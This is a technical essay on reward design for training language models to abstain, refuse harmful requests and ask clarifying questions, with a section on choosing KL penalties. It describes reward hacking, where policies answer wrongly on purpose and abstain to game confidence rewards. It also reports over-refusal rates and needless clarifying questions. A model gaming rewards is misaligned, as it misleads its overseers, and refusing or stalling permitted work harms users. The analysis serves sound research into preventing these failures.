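The weight $w$ must be chosen carefully, because some values reward deliberately wrong answers. With $w = 2$, the honest answer earns −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. The same is true whenever $p$ is below one half, so the policy can raise its score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting no confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) observed this kind of reward hacking in training. Under two exploitable rewards, one logarithmic and one based on the Brier score, accuracy generally fell, and abstentions rose because the models used them as an easy way to be wrong. Rewards designed to remove the incentive didn't have this effect. If abstentions rise under a confidence reward, the model may therefore be gaming the reward, and falling accuracy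 on answerable questions would reveal this.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) measures confidence by agreement among samples. The policy answers each question ten times, labeling each answer "sure" or "unsure", and another model groups answers with the same meaning. "Sure" earns a point if at least five of the ten answers are in the same group; otherwise, "unsure" does. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the policy from repeating the same wrong answer.

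They compared this with R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches a model to abstain on the questions it originally got wrong. They trained Llama 3 8B with each method and gave it a combined score for answering and abstaining well. On the kind of question used in training, R-Tuning scored 79.0 and reinforcement learning with the confidence reward scored 74.3. On TriviaQA, general knowledge questions that neither method trained on, R-Tuning scored 49.5 and the confidence reward 70.8. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68.4% to 26.3% after R-Tuning, but only to 61.7% with the confidence reward. The R-Tuning model had apparently learned to abstain on unfamiliar kinds of question, including many it could have answered.

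Agreement among responses is a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous, though. If nine of ten responses to "Who played Annie?" name the same actress, An and Xu's reward favors confidence. But those responses agree because they assume the same film, and the reward would train away the uncertainty that should lead the policy to hedge or ask a question.

### Refusing harmful requests

RLVR affects refusals differently from abstentions. On a math problem, the policy can lose a point for saying "I don't know", but there is nothing harmful to refuse. If the training set has only math and code, the reward never scores a refusal of a harmful request, so any change in refusals is a side effect, as it was when the Mistral model lost its refusals after ordinary fine-tuning.

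It is less clear how much reasoning-focused reinforcement learning erodes refusals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems making good choices, fine-tuned another on documents about AI systems making bad ones, and left a third unchanged. They then gave all three the same reasoning training. Differences between the copies persisted after that training in multiple-choice and chat tests, but not consistently in agentic tests, where a model acts through tools. This kind of training therefore doesn't necessarily erase earlier behavior, but the experiment measured good and bad choices in general, so its results may not apply to refusal rates.

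Safe behavior can also be weak in situations that its training didn't cover. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in helpful, honest and harmless behavior consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and Anthropic largely attributes their misbehavior in agentic tests to this gap. A developer who rewards refusals only in chat shouldn't assume that the model will refuse an equivalent request when it has tools to carry it out.

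Where harmful requests are part of the training, the reward has to include both kinds of mistake. Suppose a request is harmful with probability $h$, complying with a harmful request costs $C_h$, and refusing a harmless one costs $C_o$. Refusing is better when

$$h > \frac{C_o}{C_h + C_o}$$

If the penalty for harmful compliance is nine times the penalty for over-refusal, the policy should refuse once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If over-refusal carries no penalty, the policy should refuse at the slightest doubt. This incentive is the opposite of the incentive to guess, and it first affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes one way to score responses for both errors. It uses explicit rules to score whether each response meets safety standards, then uses those scores in ordinary RLHF to balance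 helpfulness against harm. Rules are also easier to update than human preference data when developers change which requests are acceptable.

A larger experiment at OpenAI suggests that a small share of data with well-chosen rewards can change behavior broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with invented conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They also trained a comparison model on the standard mix alone, with the same amount of compute. The model trained on the invented conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement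 across all 53 was 9.1 points.

The gains depended on the rewards. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, none of ten selected evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original rewards. Adding prompts that call for hedges or refusals may therefore accomplish little if the reward doesn't favor those responses. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, and results could vary more between training runs. But two other versions of the added data, one limited to health and one that excluded health and science, also produced gains outside the subjects they covered, so the gains are less likely to be the result of one lucky run.

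In one of the experiment's examples, a user whose eyes itch every spring demands a definite diagnosis. The comparison model says it is hay fever, while the trained model says that hay fever is the most likely explanation but that it can't be certain. No hedging rates are reported for either model, so the example shows the kind of change but not its size.

Refusals did increase, from 13.2% to 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. They don't account for the overall improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused. But the 12 additional refusals per 1,000 everyday conversations could be over-refusals or refusals that the comparison model should have made too, and the total doesn't show which.

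Matched prompts could show whether a model has learned to respond to danger or just to the name of a drug. In another example, a user who is stopping a benzodiazepine while home alone wants calming movies rather than a doctor. The comparison model recommends movies, while the trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and suggests medical help. In a harmless version of the prompt, the user would ask for the same movies after a slow taper supervised by a doctor. If the trained model simply recommends some, it has learned to respond to the danger, whereas a refusal or another long warning would mean it has learned to react to the drug's name.

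## Setting rewards for asking clarifying questions

A clarifying question helps only after the user replies, so a reward based on a single response doesn't measure its benefit. Abstain-R1 rewards the model for identifying the missing information, which is close to rewarding a clarifying question, but scoring ends before the user can supply that information.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a request has two readings, and the likelier one has probability 0.7. A correct answer earns one point, and asking costs 0.1 for the user's time and patience. Guessing the likelier reading earns 0.7 on average. Asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, provided that the user's reply settles the meaning and the policy then answers correctly. If the likelier reading has probability $q$ and asking costs $c$, asking is better when

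$$1 - c > q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1 - q > c$$

Asking pays whenever the chance of misreading the request exceeds the cost of the question.

A single-turn grader reverses this ranking. It still gives the guess 0.7 on average, but it gives the question zero, or −0.1 if it penalizes asking. Human annotators can make the same mistake. If 70% of them have the more likely reading in mind, they will compare a complete, correct answer with a response that doesn't answer.

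The calculation assumes a capable policy and a helpful user. If the policy answers correctly with probability $a$ once it has the right reading, and the reply settles the meaning with probability $r$, asking is better when

$$a\,r\,(1-q) > c$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, the left side is 0.09, so the policy should guess.

Users can also correct a wrong guess. If they lose $d$ points by making a correction and it always leads to the right answer, asking is better only when $(1-q)d > c$, so in the example $d$ would have to exceed one third. Someone who asked "Who played Annie?" and got the wrong actress can name the film, if they notice the mistake. But an agent that misreads a request to delete files may do damage worth far more than one point, so it should ask even when a misreading is unlikely.

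### Evidence from conversations

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three "grounding acts", which speakers use to make sure they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that seek more detail, and acknowledgments such as "I see." They took 100 human conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write an alternative to every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader. GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of the supporters' turns and none of GPT-3.5's alternatives, and 3.8% of the teachers' turns and 0.6% of GPT-3.5's. These rates are over all turns, most of which don't call for a question.

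To find out which training stage was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and tested ten checkpoints from each stage on the emotional support conversations. Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on how closely the timing of the model's grounding acts matched that of the human ones. During DPO, the match worsened for all three acts. But the rate of clarifying questions didn't fall. It was 0.5% after fine-tuning and 0.9% after DPO, with wide margins of error. DPO therefore seems to have affected when this model asked clarifying questions more than how often it asked them.

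The preference data show a bias against questions. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures include closing offers such as "Would you like more detail?", so the bias against clarifying questions could be larger or smaller.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, a later study of real conversation logs, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the turns in WildChat and Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. Human assistants in MultiWOZ, a set of booking conversations, clarified at the same rate as the models, so 2% is not clearly too low. A stronger sign of trouble is that users rephrased or corrected their requests in about 23% of turns with the models, but in only 7% with human assistants. The models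 also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Booking a hotel is a narrower task than most chatbot requests, which could explain part of both differences.

Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, the chance that a user tried to repair a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after a previous attempt. Asking a clarifying question early might prevent repeated misunderstandings, although some may occur because the request is hard for the model throughout.

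The same team built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Models get credit for clarifying or following up when a request needs it, and for doing neither when it doesn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that generation were right on 96% of the requests that needed neither, but took the right initiative on only 2.2% of the others. The labels are noisy because they come from a model that predicts from the opening request how the user will continue, and that model was only modestly better than chance. The researchers kept its most confident correct predictions, which should reduce the noise.

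### Preference labels from the next turn

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) scored clarifying questions by the answers they led to. It used factual questions for which annotators had recorded several acceptable answers, and simulated one user per answer. For each factual question, the policy proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the policy then answered. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied. The rankings were used to make preference pairs for DPO.

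Suppose three simulated users ask "Who played Annie?", each about a different film. Naming one actress satisfies one user. Asking which film they mean satisfies all three if the policy can then answer correctly for each film. If it can answer for only one, asking also satisfies one user, and the tie goes to the direct answer. This tie rule is the only penalty for asking, so a question that satisfies eight users in ten beats an answer that satisfies seven. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the two would score the same.

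Zhang and colleagues compared training labels taken from the next turn with labels from a standard single-turn reward model. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, policies that always asked a clarifying question scored 4 to 6 points higher with the next-turn labels on answer F1, which measures how well answers match the accepted ones. Some of the benefit of asking may come from the simulation, because the simulated user had access to the expected answer, whereas real users usually don't know it. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that stated the answer, but subtler hints could have remained. With Llama 2, asking raised the score even on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3.

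They also trained policies to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 policy asked 56% of the time, and its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It was better at recognizing when it could answer a clear question correctly, at 61.9% against 55.4%. The training labels reward a question for leading to a better answer, which depends on what the policy knows as well as on whether the request is ambiguous.

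### Rewards over several turns

*CollabLLM* extends the same idea to longer conversations. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response $m$ by simulating several possible continuations $f$ of the conversation so far, $h$, and averaging the reward of the whole exchange for a user with goal $g$:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

The reward $R^*$ is a score for completing the task plus a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a length penalty of up to one point. Simulating only the next few turns limits the compute needed.

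In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. In one response, the model writes the function immediately, assuming the user wants lowercase text with common words removed. In the other, it asks about such choices first. A single-turn judge of helpfulness preferred the guess, while the multi-turn reward strongly favored the question. A single-turn check of the task gave both responses zero, because the guess was wrong and the question contained no code.

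Training Llama 3.1 8B this way improved task scores by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline in simulated conversations. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. A few participants complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the clarifying question itself, regardless of whether the task succeeds. The model, Qwen2.5 7B, writes its reasoning and any question inside separate tags. One part of the reward checks the tags, which is meant to teach the model when to ask. The other part is a judge's rating of the question's relevance, clarity and usefulness, to teach it what to ask. On simulated bookings from MultiWOZ 2.4, task success rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

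Those results show that good questions help when requests are ambiguous, but the reward favors producing a question and, as Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge, has no penalty for a needless one. The training conversations were built around ambiguities, and both training and testing drew on the same part of MultiWOZ. Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary, since DPO on pairs of conversations with and without clarification reached 45.73%.

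A 2026 method, CIGAsk, rewards both the decision to ask and the content of the question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add two terms to a score for the final answer. The first is a bonus based on labels of which requests are ambiguous:

| Request | Asks | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The second term measures how much the user's reply $u$ raises the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ under a frozen reference model:

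$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

where $h$ includes the question. "Could you provide more context?" earns little if the reply only restates the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" earns more if the reply gives the missing year. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables with each combination of rewards:

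| Reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| With information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| With ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

These are single training runs, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is large. Letting the conversation continue after a question did not make asking common, even though successful questions could earn a reward. The policy hardly asked at the start, and the information-gain reward can only reinforce questions that appear in the rollouts. The bonus has a similar limit. If every rollout for an ambiguous request answers directly, all of them lose 0.3 and their rewards relative to each other don't change.

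### Agents that ask before acting

An agent that misreads a task can waste many steps before anyone notices. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied coding agents that had to fix software from descriptions with key details removed. A separate 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, asked questions before the agent began, and GPT-5 answered them as a simulated user who had the full description.

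| Questions from | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No one, with the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI made up three-quarters of the drop in success rate caused by missing details. It succeeded on only three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions.

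Running the coding agent to the end for every set of questions would have taken too much compute, so the reward scores the questions themselves. It checks that they don't ask for information already in the description and don't repeat each other or a stock template. It also checks that they ask for things the user can supply and target the details that matter most for success, such as error messages. Without the check on what users can supply, success fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. A question like "What is the internal execution order of the middleware stack?" may be relevant, but the person reporting a bug probably can't answer it, so its $r$ in the earlier calculation is close to zero.

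An agent can also look for the answer itself. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents question a simulated client before writing software. Its instructions tell the agent to inspect the existing code and files first and not to open with a generic questionnaire. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that agents ask only when they expect a question to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve their use of tools. Many coding benchmarks can't reward agents for asking questions, or for asking only useful ones. *RealSWE* (2026) recommends targeted questions before coding, but notes that its own tests, like other SWE-bench-style tests, give the agent one request and no chance to reply.

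### Counting needless questions

As with abstentions, the rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous requests means little without the rate on clear ones. On a set of questions it hadn't trained on, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from the original model's 90.4%. It therefore asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear questions, though Wu and colleagues describe this result as maintaining high accuracy on clear inputs.

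The effect on users depends on what share of requests are ambiguous. If 10% of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 53 of those and about 249 of the clear ones, so 82% of its questions would be unnecessary. With the values from the first example, each question about an ambiguous request gains 0.2 and each question about a clear one loses 0.1. CollabLLM's changes would then be a net benefit only if at least 20% of requests were ambiguous. By the same calculation, CIGAsk's full reward does better than the final-answer reward once about 13% are ambiguous.

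Developers can use the penalty for needless questions to set how likely ambiguity must be before the reward favors asking. CIGAsk's bonus favors asking when the chance that a request is ambiguous exceeds one third, and the threshold is lower if asking also improves the final answer. Doubling the penalty for asking about clear requests would raise the bonus's threshold to one half. Either penalty works only if training includes plenty of clear requests.

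Instructions are less precise. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of turns, up from 11%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. The timing of its clarifying questions matched that of the human ones no better than chance.

### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these methods train with simulated users. CLARITI's reward doesn't need them, but its tests used them. Simulated users tend to be more patient and better informed than real ones. They nearly always reply, and many have the full goal or even the answer in their instructions. This makes $r$ too high and $c$ too low, so a policy can learn to ask questions that real users would ignore or couldn't answer.

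In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B that differed only in the user simulator used for training. One simulator was a model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written in WildChat. Training against the role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people, participants preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly improve the result.

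The participants judged help with writing in general, so the gap may be larger or smaller for clarifying questions. Role-play does not always fail, either, since CollabLLM trained with role-played users and still did better with real people. The safer conclusion is that a gain measured with the training simulator is weak evidence of a gain with real users.

A cheaper check is to test the policy with a simulator it never trained against. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9, almost ten points below the assistant trained with that simulator. This gap was an early sign of the result with real people. For clarifying questions, the test should include simulated users who reply vaguely, don't know the answer, or leave the conversation. The auditor can also delete the user's reply to each question and have the policy answer again. If the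 answer is just as good without the reply, the question was probably unnecessary.

Even a varied simulator relies on an assumption about how much a question annoys people. A small trial can measure this by randomly assigning real users to a policy that asks clarifying questions or one that answers directly, then comparing how many finish their task and how long they take. It can also record how many users give up after a question.

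## Choosing the divergence penalty and its strength

Even a carefully designed reward will often score a clarifying question slightly below a direct answer. How much of the 2% remains after training depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Developers choose the penalty's strength, β, and sometimes its direction. Nearly all the experiments on this choice measured correct answers to math, coding or database problems, so applying their results to clarifying questions is an inference.

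### The best policy under each penalty

With the usual reverse KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, treat each $\pi(y)$ as a free variable and add a multiplier $\nu$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative for every response is zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \nu = 0$$

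Solving for $\pi(y)$ and collecting the constants into a normalizer $Z$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With a forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the same steps lead to $R(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = \Lambda$, and so to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the one number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive both formulas.

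Suppose the reference policy asks a clarifying question 2% of the time, and asking earns 0.1 less than the alternatives, which all earn the same. With reverse KL and β = 0.1, asking has a weight of $0.02 \times e^{-1} = 0.0074$ against 0.98 for everything else, which comes to 0.75%. With forward KL, let $d$ be the difference between $\Lambda$ and the alternatives' reward. The probabilities sum to one when

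$$0.1\left(\frac{0.98}{d} + \frac{0.02}{d + 0.1}\right) = 1$$

This gives $d \approx 0.099$ and a rate of $0.1 \times 0.02/0.199$, or 1.0%. Other values of β give:

| Reward gap | β | Rate with reverse KL | Rate with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | About one in a million | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | About one in $10^{45}$ | 0.02% |
| 0 | Any | 2% | 2% |

With reverse KL, the rate falls exponentially as β shrinks. With forward KL and a small β, the rate is roughly $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$ divided by the reward gap, so cutting β tenfold cuts the rate tenfold.

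Training can also remove a behavior that is nearly certain. If the reference policy refuses a harmful request 99% of the time but the reward model scores compliance 0.1 higher, the best policy under reverse KL still refuses 97% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 0.4% of the time at β = 0.01. Forward KL would keep refusals at about 10% at β = 0.01. But forward KL also preserves rare harmful responses, and a developer would much prefer that these occur one time in a million than 0.18% of the time.

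The table assumes that all the alternatives earn the same reward. If some direct answers score higher than others, the policy can move toward the best ones, reducing the rate of asking more than a comparison of average rewards would suggest. Suppose a fixed answer key gives one point to half the direct answers and zero to the other half, while a question always earns 0.5. The average rewards are equal, but with reverse KL and β = 0.1 the rate of asking falls from 2% to 0.03%.

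### Does reverse KL seek modes?

Reverse and forward KL penalties have the same effect when rewards are equal. At β = 0.1 with unequal rewards, they differ by a quarter of a percentage point, much less than the effect of lowering β to 0.01. The table therefore does not fit well with the slogan that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mass-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength, the reward gaps and the reference probabilities, and only secondarily on the penalty's direction.

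They count a policy as covering the good responses only if all of them have high probability, so 0.18% and one in a million both fail. But to collect one clarifying question, a developer would need to sample about 550 responses in the first case and about a million in the second. The direction of the divergence can therefore matter a great deal for rare behavior once β is small compared with the reward gap.

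The slogan comes from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target. A reverse KL penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference policy, but maximizing the whole objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by reward. If the model can match $\pi^*$ exactly, minimizing the KL to $\pi^*$ in either direction gives the same policy. If $\pi^*$ has almost no clarifying questions, a perfectly optimized policy will also have almost none.

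GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that a forward KL penalty does not make training follow a forward KL gradient toward any fixed target, because the reward is still averaged over the policy's own samples. Following a forward KL gradient toward the reweighted policy would amount to supervised fine-tuning on that policy's samples. Fine-tuning on responses filtered by reward approximates this.

The slogan matters again when the model can't represent its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example with three-token sequences, where each token is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy chooses the last token based only on the second. Ideally, a policy trained with a small β would produce only the nine correct sequences, in their original proportions, but this policy can't. Under the reverse KL objective,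 it put 97% of its probability on three sequences at β = 0.2, and 97% on a single sequence at β = 0.1. The best forward KL fit to the ideal policy covered far more of the correct sequences, but its output was correct only 39% of the time, barely above the original 35%. Real models are much more flexible, so the example shows that this collapse is possible but not how severe it is in practice.

### Correcting the reward instead

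Since the reward and the penalty together define the best policy, a developer can also change the reward. Under reverse KL, two responses are equally likely in the best policy when the difference in their rewards cancels the difference in their reference probabilities:

$$R(y_2) - R(y_1) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues build this condition into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the sampled responses with a reward of at least $\tau$, it picks as an anchor $z$ the one that the reference policy finds most probable. It then gives every response $y$ above the threshold the reward

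$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Rare good responses get a bonus just large enough to make all good responses equally likely in the best policy.

In one test, Qwen2.5 3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, whereas many MARA runs kept producing both at nearly equal rates. This supports the method. But with equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the objective alone doesn't explain a complete collapse. Random variation in which responses the policy sampled probably contributed.

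The results were weaker in a test with creative chat prompts on Qwen3 1.7B. The model gave an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of response before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after two ordinary methods, 4.1 after MARA with reverse KL, and 4.6 after MARA with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result suggests a real gain. MARA scored no higher than the ordinary methods on a separate measure of differences in meaning.

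MARA would need changes before it could protect clarifying questions. A question with a reward of 0.9 gets no bonus if the threshold is 0.95. The bonus also depends on the probability of one exact wording, and long responses are improbable because they have many tokens. At β = 0.01, a response $e^{100}$ times less probable than the anchor gains one point of reward. Worse, if the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful response a high score, a rarer response gets a larger bonus.

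A safer variant would label the sampled responses by behavior and give every clarifying question the same bonus. With reverse KL and β = 0.01, a bonus that made the questions' reward equal to that of the alternatives would keep their rate at 2%. Adding another 0.039 (β times the natural logarithm of 98/2) would raise the rate to 50%. But neither MARA nor this variant can reward a question that the policy never samples.

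### Experiments on the direction of the penalty

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a clear advantage for forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight responses to each training problem from the original model. On problems that the model usually solves, training doesn't use the reward and only penalizes divergence from the original model, using saved correct responses. On harder problems, training uses the reward without a penalty.

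They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries and measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The last column below shows average results across six sets of math problems, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Method | Database test like the training data, 16 attempts | Other databases, 16 attempts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
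| GRPO without a penalty | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL with forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL with Jensen–Shannon | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Reverse KL did as well as forward KL on problems like those in training. DPH-RL did better on other problems, especially math, where reverse KL did worse than no penalty. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 Math 7B on math instead, every method raised the average, and forward KL scored only slightly higher than reverse KL (70.4% versus 68.0%).

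Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite. They point out that the usual penalty charges each token only for its own divergence, even though an early token changes everything that follows. Their method, FRPO, adjusts the advantage $\hat{A}$, which is a response's score relative to its group, by charging each token for later divergence too:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A} - \beta\sum_{j \ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

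When Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3 1.7B, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six math benchmarks. On MATH500, it scored 84.8% and forward KL scored 75.6%. But after they subtracted a rough baseline from the penalty, reverse KL fell to 68.3% on MATH500 while forward KL barely changed, at 75.2%, so this implementation detail mattered more than the direction. They suggest that forward KL did worse because it kept entropy higher than is useful for math. If so, the result gives little reason to avoid forward KL when the goal is to keep an uncommon behavior.

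DPH-RL and FRPO made different comparisons. DPH-RL computes forward KL on responses from the original model, so the training data can include behavior that the current policy has stopped showing. FRPO computes both forward and reverse KL on the current policy's samples. DPH-RL also applies its penalty only to problems the model already solves, and its Jensen–Shannon version in the table used a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the reverse KL baseline. Its benefit may therefore come from using the original model's responses, from leaving harder problems unpenalized or from the larger weight, as well as from the direction of the KL.

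Neither group measured clarifying questions, and DPH-RL as published would do little to preserve them because its correctness filter would discard them. A developer could adapt the method by saving the reference policy's responses to ambiguous prompts, unfiltered, and training on them without the task reward. About 2% of those responses would be clarifying questions, however rarely the current policy produced them.

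### On-policy training and forgetting

Two other papers seem to suggest that a penalty is hardly needed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on math, science questions and tool use. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty hurt performance on older benchmarks much less than supervised fine-tuning did. They propose that this happens because reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original policy, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward a distant one.

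They found that the forward KL between the original and trained policies, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting. Lambert cites an $R^2$ of 0.96, but that figure comes from a small image classifier, and the $R^2$ for language models was 0.71. In the image task, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the accurate policy closest to the original. So the learned distribution seems to matter more than the algorithm.

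Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Forgetting was usually about equally low with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They therefore attribute the low forgetting to training on the model's own samples rather than to the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on responses generated once, before training, still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it. Of these experiments, theirs is the most relevant to refusals because two of the five tests in their forgetting score concern safety, but the score is an average and could hide a loss of refusals.

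They also examine the slogan in a toy model where one peak represents old knowledge and another the new task. When the policy could form only one peak, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When it could form two, reverse KL moved the new peak into place and left the old one almost unchanged, while forward KL took some probability from the old peak. These results concern the divergence from a target that already includes the new task, so they don't show which direction to use for a penalty.

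*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning forgets little, while Li and colleagues measured large losses without a penalty. Much of the difference is probably due to what they measured. The first two papers mainly track ordinary accuracy, which depends on what a model usually does. Li and colleagues used pass@k with many attempts, which also depends on what it does occasionally. A policy can keep its usual answers while losing rare behaviors, such as a clarifying question it asks 2% of the time.

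A small divergence doesn't mean that rare behaviors survive, either. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training finds the fully successful policy closest to the original in reverse KL. If clarifying questions count as failures, that policy never asks one. As in the earlier 90/8/2 example, removing them adds only 0.02 to the reverse KL. The loss would show up in forward KL, but only on ambiguous prompts. Math prompts probably include few of these, so a developer who trains on math and monitors the divergence there could miss the loss.

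Without any penalty, even equal rewards don't keep the rate at 2%. Dymetman notes that all policies that always succeed then get the same score, whether they spread probability over many responses or put it all on one. If questions and answers both earn one point, asking 0%, 2% or 100% of the time is equally good, so the objective doesn't restore the rate after chance has moved it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, saw such a drift in a one-layer model that learned to find paths through a network. Without a penalty, the model kept losing diversity after it could solve every training problem. A KL penalty preserved diversity but sometimes reduced accuracy.

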